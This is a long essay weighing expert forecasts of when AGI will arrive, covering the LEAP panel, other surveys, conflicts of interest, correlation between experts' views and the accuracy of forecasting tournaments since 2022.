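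This result counts against the claim that AGI requires only larger models and more computing power. But the question contained no date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" either because she thinks AGI needs one more idea, which she expects somebody to have by 2030, or because she thinks AGI is a century away. Respondents may also have interpreted "current approaches" differently. Since 2024 companies have trained models to reason through problems step by step, and a respondent who considered this a new method might expect it to lead to AGI even if scaling alone would not.

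A more recent poll shows that the two beliefs do occur together. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian site Playtech. Some 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so 66% thought it was already here or would arrive within five years. Yet 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

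Of the 103 respondents, 68 put AGI within five years or thought it had already arrived, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Some of them may have been inconsistent, especially any who thought AGI already existed and still needed a breakthrough, but expecting a breakthrough soon is a coherent view.

Most respondents to the Cybernews poll gave a short timeline, but the poll is weak evidence. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a news site's online poll of researchers is unlikely to have one. The poll also defines AGI loosely, as a system that can do "a wide range" of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including some it wasn't trained for. A generous reader could say that systems in 2026 already meet that definition, and more than a fifth of respondents said so.

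*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could support that almost regardless of when they expect AGI, so polls about policy can't substitute for surveys about timelines.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. It surveys the same people repeatedly over three years, so that changes in the results reflect changes of mind and not a new sample. Philip Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan, whose work sceptics of short timelines rely on, helped design the panel and co-wrote its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

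The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as does a large sample of the American public.

Not all of the 339 panelists are outsiders, since some of the 76 in the industry group work for companies that build frontier models. Even if all 76 did, they would make up only 22% of the panel. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so leaving out the industry group would probably change little.

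The economists aren't much more sceptical than the computer scientists, which is some evidence against dismissing their forecasts as ignorance of the technology. The industry group doesn't stand out either, as it probably would if a salary from the industry produced short timelines. The heads of the leading AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel as a whole, so their forecasts aren't simply what everyone with technical knowledge believes.

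### What LEAP found about AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, using a demanding definition set out in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

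Because the definition covers every such occupation, a system that outperformed the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre diplomat would not meet it. Many people who forecast AGI within a few years are thinking of a less demanding milestone.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this kind of AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

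The year 2050 is often quoted without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% removes that condition and lowers the chance of AGI from 25% to 20% by 2039 and from 50% to 40% by 2050. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057. This calculation is rough because it treats medians from separate questions as if one person had given them all.

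On these figures, the typical expert in the panel gives AGI somewhat less than a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. That is too high to dismiss, but far lower than the chance Kokotajlo or the company leaders give. It is also close to the invented 20% that the reader in the earlier examples started with.

LEAP's date is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and should therefore take longer. LEAP also asked its question more than a year later, after AI had improved quickly. But the surveys had different respondents, AI Impacts averages curves while LEAP reports the median answer, and LEAP's wording makes people think about whole occupations. A difference of this size between two surveys isn't surprising given the 56-year gap within a single survey.

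### Where the panel parts from the short timelines

The panel expects AI to keep improving. Asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. So the typical expert expects AI to do a full day's programming work about 20 years before it outperforms nearly all professionals in every office job.

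Kokotajlo expects a much shorter interval because he thinks automated programming will speed up the research that produces AGI. Much of his disagreement with the panel is about what happens after AI becomes good at software. The panel can expect a later date without doubting today's progress, so better scores on programming tests wouldn't by themselves settle who is right.

The experts also expect AI to have large effects on society by 2040. The institute asked them to rate its impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The last two add up to 35%, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 calculated from the panel's medians. The comparison is rough because a few very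 high answers can raise an average more than a median, but it suggests that some panellists expect a transformation from systems that would fail the institute's test for AGI.

Their views changed only slightly over the previous nine months. On the same scale, where 8 is the level of electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among the 264 people who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

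The panel could still be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its median expert has substantially underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

The experts on the panel also disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a question about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less, so the median is a poor summary of their views.

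### Asking experts what other experts will say

LEAP's first report misstated what one of its survey results meant. The institute described three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Nobody will be able to measure objectively which scenario fits best, so the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each one when the time came. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the report presented this as a 23% probability that rapid progress would happen.

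A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the panellists had given no such probability, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who writes critically about AI forecasts, published an explanation of the error. Suppose one panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to vote mistakenly for "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everybody will vote for it, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 23%, so their answers don't show that the first sees no chance of rapid progress while the second sees a 23% chance.

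The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the point and rewrote the passage, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected report gives the result as a prediction about how panellists will vote. The reader also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable systems. Panellists who expected less capable systems had no suitable option, which might have made the whole panel look more optimistic than it was.

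The 2026 question about AGI also depends on what panellists will say, but it avoids the worst of this problem. Panellists estimate the chance that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. That either happens or it doesn't, so a probability makes sense. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect, a majority might not agree until several years after it first appeared. A panellist who expected this delay would give a later date than the one on which she expects AGI to arrive.

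### Well-known experts on the other side

A list of famous doubters would be easy to compile and would prove as little as Roose's list. The doubters' claims are still worth knowing, because newspapers tend to assume that every critic of large language models thinks AGI is far off.

Gary Marcus has stated the most precise doubts about early dates. He sees almost no chance of AGI by early 2028, and in December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that no AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks they had listed by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Neither the forecast nor the bet gives a median date for AGI. Someone could agree with both and still expect AGI in 2034, which would be a short timeline.

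Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the question of when AGI will arrive. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that people wrongly treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence and underestimate how much common sense involves. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she added that researchers don't agree on what AGI means. Her arguments are reasons to distrust confident early dates, but they don't provide an alternative date.

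Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that large language models were a dead end. He thinks a truly intelligent system has to learn continually from its own experience. But he doesn't think AGI is far off. In talks during the 2010s, he gave human-level AI about an even chance by 2040. He has worked with Keen Technologies, a start-up that hopes to reach AGI by a different route, so he has some commercial interests.

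Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the most famous critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He worked for Meta until late 2025 and then founded AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He now has a financial and reputational stake in the failure of the rival approach. If we discount executives' forecasts of early AGI because of self-interest, we should discount LeCun's doubts about language models for the same reason.

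Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Many people took this as a sceptical forecast, but only because people in San Francisco were talking about two or three years. His date of about 2035 is just within the limit for a short timeline and about 15 years earlier than LEAP's conditional median. Karpathy ran an education start-up at the time of the interview, but he co-founded OpenAI and later returned to work there, so he should be labelled a former employee.

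### Where short timelines are normal

The famous experts' short timelines are typical among leaders of work on AI safety and other threats to human survival. In February 2026, 59 of these leaders estimated when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. Those jobs include a good deal of physical work, and several respondents said they would have given an earlier date for desk jobs alone.

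Few of them would work on AI safety if they thought AGI was a century away, so the result reflects who chooses that work as well as what the evidence supports. The organisers had also invited mostly people who shared a particular outlook, as one attendee complained. Kokotajlo's dates look ordinary in this group but unusual among the researchers in AI Impacts' sample. A journalist who finds outside experts by asking one safety researcher to recommend another will conclude that nearly everyone outside the companies expects AGI by the mid-2030s.

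Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls that timing an outlier and says that most people in the AI safety community still expect such extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Christiano also isn't an outside expert, because he sits on OpenAI's board.

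Some people outside that circle have recently moved towards its view. Mowshowitz reports that Patel, whose guests included both Sutton and Karpathy, now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain. These changes followed METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. LEAP asked its question about AGI six months before that report, and AI Impacts collected its latest answers almost two years before it, so neither survey can show whether the wider field has moved too.

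## How independent the outside experts are

An expert can be independent of AI companies' money, of their information or of other experts' opinions, but few people are independent of all three. Ben Buchanan, for example, took no money from the companies but depended on them to some extent for facts. An expert who ignores the companies altogether can still get her AGI timeline from a colleague.

### Money and careers

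Hinton has investments in AI, although he is the usual example of an expert with no commercial interest in it. He worked part-time for Google for ten years after it bought his start-up in 2013, and he was an early investor in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. Soon after leaving Google, he said at an MIT Technology Review conference that he would keep his stake in Cohere, partly because the people at Cohere were his friends. Whether he counts as an outside expert therefore depends on whether Cohere counts as a frontier company, and its models have generally trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

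Bengio's links to the companies are less direct. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, named Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, among its early backers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested in it. Their donations to LawZero did not come from Anthropic, and both donors had supported work on AI risk for years before the company existed, so Bengio is still an outsider. Kokotajlo is harder to classify. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back departing employees' shares, which left him free to keep his, so he may still own part of the company.

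Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, also links many of the groups that produce or publicise forecasts. It has funded AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute, GovAI and 80,000 Hours. When it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky took a job there in 2025. Forecasters also move between these groups. Kokotajlo worked at AI Impacts before he joined OpenAI, and Cotra wrote a widely used forecast of transformative AI at Open Philanthropy before she moved to METR.

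The shared funder shows little sign of favouring early dates. Expert surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts both gave much later dates than Kokotajlo's. But a funder can still influence which questions people study. Donors who worry about AI will pay for a lot of research on when AGI will arrive, so journalists will find plenty of forecasts to quote, whatever dates they give.

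Disclosures can also come late. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, built FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, with OpenAI's money. Its contract barred it from disclosing this until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who funded it. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies, though it uses free model access and computing credits from them.

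Sceptics have interests too. Gary Marcus writes a newsletter and published a book against the industry, *Taming Silicon Valley*, in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* the same year and ran a newsletter of the same name. Their reputations would suffer if AGI arrived in 2028, just as Kokotajlo's would if it hadn't arrived by 2040. LeCun and Sutton have tied their work to rival methods. Believers sell books as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

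Small interests like these make little difference. In the earlier example, an outside expert would say "soon" 40% of the time even if AGI weren't near. If a book contract or a few shares raised that to 45%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.8, and a reader who started with a 20% probability that AGI is near would move to 31% instead of 33%. An interest makes an opinion worthless only if it is large enough to determine what the person says, as it may be for a chief executive.

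### What employees can see

Outsiders can look up grants and shareholdings, but not a company's unreleased work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. An employee who has used them knows something about next year's products that an outside expert such as Hinton doesn't.

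Access to unreleased models can change how fast progress appears to be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be consistent with Anthropic having made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, while the unreleased models rule that out. But Anthropic had already reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, and METR's estimate on the company's own index of test scores was only slightly higher, at 1.9 times, because it included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two estimates is well within the uncertainty.

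Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that outsiders struggle to get a clear sense of how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the frontier companies. ETV Bharat reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders who want to see more have to accept the company's terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. They also interviewed only about 15 employees. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence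 they can't see. Not wanting to help rivals go faster is a sensible reason for the redactions, but they also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

METR seems to have kept its own judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor.

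According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. If so, people Anthropic doesn't pay moved closer to the company's view after seeing its data. That suggests inside information does support the claim of faster progress, and that employees don't believe it only because of their pay. But the finding is only about speed, and a company can double its speed while AGI remains far away. The estimate also depends on the method, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

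Working inside a company can also distort a person's view. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. An employee there learns what AI can do in a firm that has reorganized around it, but may learn much less about what it can do in a hospital with old computers, strict privacy rules and patients who can't wait for a second attempt. An outsider who knows hospitals might better forecast the same model's effect there.

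### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic's study *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of the company's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
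|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| AI cuts the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |

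The figures on scientific studies come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. None of the questions is about AGI. A system might make one great discovery in chemistry and still fail at most office jobs, so the 91% isn't a forecast of AGI by 2030.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026) explains that the two polls also differed in method. The adults had volunteered for an online panel, and the analysts weighted their answers to match the population but left the staff's answers unweighted. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question, and the analysts excluded them. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would reduce the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Public opinion is also changing. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports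 that the public's figure was 44% when Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September.

Inside knowledge could explain the gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that Anthropic's staff have bigger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

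The self-selection that Ó hÉigeartaigh described could explain it equally well. If optimists are more likely to join Anthropic, its staff could be full of people who expect AGI soon even if nobody learned anything after arriving.

Motivated belief could also lead employees of AI companies to expect AGI soon. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and employees who own some will be richer if investors expect rapid progress. Most people would also like to think their work matters. Both pressures can bias employees who aren't lying, because people often come to believe what suits them.

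All three explanations predict a large gap, so finding one is almost no evidence for any of them over the others. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong among staff and workers outside the company. 박 reports that Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different experiences of AI, not different theories of the labour market. That may be right, but it leaves open whether staff learned to expect rapid progress at Anthropic or went to work there because they already expected it.

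TecnoAndroid argues from some of the other answers that if privileged access explained the gap, staff should also think more highly of today's systems, and on complex tasks they don't. This weakens the simplest version of the inside-knowledge explanation. But employees who have watched several generations of models may know more about the rate of improvement while agreeing with everyone else about the current level. They may also have thought the question about today's systems covered only released models.

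Having a technical job and using AI regularly explains at most about a quarter of the gap between Anthropic's staff and American workers overall in how much of their work they think AI could do by 2030. Among Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI, the average estimate is 40%. That is 12 points above the figure for all American workers and 35 points below the figure for Anthropic's staff. Even the 12-point difference may reflect enthusiasts choosing to use AI more.

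Gaps like this aren't unique to one company. Pew Research Center (2025) found in surveys from 2024 that AI experts in general were far more positive about AI than the public. By contrast, LEAP's industry group gave much the same forecasts as its other experts, but the group also included people from outside the frontier companies, so we can't infer from it what happens inside Anthropic.

Better evidence would come from following the same people over time and comparing employees who differ in only one respect.

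| Evidence | If inside knowledge explains the gap | If self-selection does | If motivated belief does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by recruits on their first day and a year later | Dates become earlier after they see internal models | Dates are early from the first day | Dates become earlier as their shares grow in value |
| Staff with similar shareholdings, with and without access to unreleased models | Those with access give earlier dates | Little difference | Little difference |
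| Former staff who have sold their shares | Dates stay early until their knowledge goes stale | Dates stay early | Dates become later |
| Predictions checked in 2027 | Staff are more accurate than outsiders | Staff are too optimistic | Staff are too optimistic |

Anthropic could make the second comparison now, since its poll covered every department, including people who never work on models. Everyone will soon be able to make the last one, because about nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to carry out a scientific study by 2027, and most of the public don't. One correct prediction wouldn't prove much, since an optimist is also right when progress happens to be fast, but several correct predictions on different kinds of question would be hard to explain by bias.

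### When agreement adds evidence

Kevin Roose's argument also relies on there being several outside experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how much weight a layperson should give to the number of experts on each side when the layperson can't follow their arguments. He argued that a guru's thousand devoted followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word if they would believe him whether or not he was right.

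Goldman called such a follower a **non-discriminating reflector**. If X is the guru, Y is the follower and they are discussing some claim, the condition is:

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is true) = P(Y agrees, given that X asserts the claim and it is false)

Once the reader has heard X, the likelihood ratio of Y's agreement is the left side divided by the right, which is 1. But a follower can be useful without being wholly independent. Suppose Y gets the idea from X but checks the reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong. Y's agreement then has a ratio of 1.5. If X's own ratio is 2, the two together have a ratio of 3, which raises the reader's probability from 20% to 43%. Goldman's point therefore depends on whether people check what they repeat, and many scientists do.

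The argument for trusting the majority of a large group goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. Its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time. In a group of 101, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time if everyone copies one person's answer.

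The theorem also implies that if each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less accurate. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent people is right about 2% of the time. Experts could be wrong more often than right if they shared a tendency to mistake good test results for general ability, or to assume that past disappointments will continue. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2004) showed that a jury whose members all rely on the same evidence can't do better than that evidence allows, however large the jury is. If the available trends point the wrong way 30% of the time, even infinitely many people who interpret them perfectly will be wrong 30% of the time.

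Most real groups are neither independent nor perfect copies of one another. For numerical forecasts, such as the year of AGI, statisticians measure the overlap by the correlation between the forecasters' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if one person's error reveals nothing about another's and 1 if they all make the same error. Suppose each forecast has an error of variance σ², a measure of its typical size. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n, compared with σ² ÷ n if the forecasts were independent. The correlated group is therefore as accurate as a smaller independent one, with this many members:

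effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts count as | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, a group of any size counts as no more than two independent experts, so a list of 100 experts is hardly better than a list of five. Adding someone from a different background, whose errors have other causes, would help more.

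In the continuing example, a reader starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and each outside expert who says "soon" has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five independent experts multiply the odds by 32, which gives odds of 8 and a probability of 89%. If all five repeat one source, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 33%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they count as about 1.7 independent experts, and the probability rises to roughly 44%. The same five people can therefore justify a probability anywhere from 33% to 89%, depending on how they reached their views.

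Nobody can measure how correlated the experts' errors about AGI dates are until AGI arrives. For the famous short timelines, the correlation is probably well above zero, since several of them use METR's time-horizon data. 80,000 Hours notes that Eli Lifland, one of the leaders of the forecasting group Samotsvety, also worked on *AI 2027*, so a reader who cites both forecasts as separate support counts him twice. The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, some from the AI companies, but they all approved one text, so it doesn't provide 22 independent opinions.

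### Who enters the field

Experts who never speak to each other can still make the same error if they entered the field for the same reason. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compared past forecasts of human-level AI from different groups, using an updated version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala had studied. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists, and 2101 for everyone else.

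AI Impacts' figures describe the pattern as of 2015, before modern language models. People made the underlying statements over a period of at least 12 years, so some of the differences may reflect when they spoke. But AGI researchers were more optimistic than other AI researchers throughout the range, by about five years among the most optimistic in each group and by 60 or more years among the least optimistic.

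AI Impacts suggested that either some groups had better information or the most optimistic people had chosen to work on AGI. Such selection can skew a field's forecasts even if nobody is biased. Suppose AGI is 30 years away, and of 1,000 students, half guess 15 years and half guess 45, so their average is right. If 40% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists go into AGI research, the field has 200 optimists and 50 pessimists. Its average forecast is 21 years, which is nine years too early. The students who stay out have an average forecast of 33 years, which is three years too late.

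Relying on the best-informed people will therefore bring in some of this bias, but avoiding it by asking people in other fields will lose some knowledge. Asking AI researchers in general is a compromise, because they understand the methods but most entered the field to improve translation, vision or statistics, not because they expected AGI.

Their views also differ for reasons that seem to have little to do with the evidence. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia put high-level machine intelligence 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. Both groups published at the same conferences and could read the same papers. More than half of the respondents also thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date, even though the answers varied enormously.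 People may mistake the opinions of nearby colleagues for those of the whole field.

### Shared evidence and sceptical circles

Defenders of short timelines can reply that experts may rely on the same evidence if that evidence is good. Ten doctors who see a broken wrist on the same X-ray aren't independent, but the patient doesn't need ten separate X-rays to believe them. Their agreement makes a misreading unlikely. But if the hospital mixed up the patients' files, all ten would be wrong.

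The correlation formula allows for this because it applies to experts' errors, not their opinions. If experts agree because they have all read good evidence correctly, their errors are small, and it hardly matters how correlated those errors are. Shared evidence is a problem when it might mislead. If METR's measurements overstate how well AI handles untidy real work, every forecast based on them will be too early by a similar amount, and the number of forecasts will make the mistake look like a consensus.

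Sceptics share evidence and colleagues too. Narayanan and Kapoor write most of their work on this subject together, so two essays they co-wrote shouldn't count as four separate opinions. Narayanan also helped design LEAP, whose panel gives a later date than the best-known believers do, though he didn't choose the panellists' answers. The physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs were in one room and could hear each other, so their reactions may not have been independent. So many sceptical articles cite Hinton's mistake about radiologists that a reader could easily take one failed forecast for several.

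Agreement between people from different circles is stronger evidence than agreement within one. LEAP's superforecasters and experts come from different professions, yet their median dates for AGI were only three years apart. Both groups answered the same question, so their errors must overlap to some extent, but they are less likely to share a professional attachment to AI than five people who have all spent their careers worrying about AI.

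## How forecasts of AI have scored since 2022

Superforecasters and AI experts can give similar dates for AGI and both be wrong. Nobody can score those dates yet, but since 2022 forecasters have also made many predictions about narrower questions, such as test results, company revenue and the use of AI at work. Enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the two groups' accuracy.

### The tournament of 2022

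The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

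By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects (MMLU), questions about long passages of text (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

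| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single low forecast for something that happened isn't in itself a mistake. Four together are harder to excuse. But all four results had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of only between about 2 and 4. If the results had been independent, the ratio would be about 65, because the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

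The experts may also have done better on AI because people tend to be optimistic about their own field. On climate technology, the same tendency made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Four good results for optimists in one field are therefore weak evidence of skill, though the climate results don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky, because different experts answered the two sets of questions.

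Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions suited such formulas because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

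### The expert panel since 2025

LEAP, the institute's recurring panel, began in 2025, when its members had seen nearly three years of ChatGPT and its rivals. They still underestimated the pace of progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for that year.

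AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who is a member of the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, and AI passed it a year early.

He blames part of his error on how he thought about percentages. At the low end of the scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%, because the score has doubled. Someone who sees that rise and expects two more points next year will badly underestimate AI's scores on a test it is about to master.

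The panel's forecasts of AI's time horizon on software tasks show a related problem. In April 2026 the best model could complete tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what the figure would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

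That was still a little below the experts' figure, but they had expected the rise to take more than eight months, and most of it appeared within three weeks. Their median is close to what the older trend would give. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December, while one that doubles every three months, as it has since 2024, reaches about 10 hours. Panellists may not have done this calculation, but Todd says he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends because he didn't know which would continue. The faster trend continued, and his own forecast of six hours looked on track in October.

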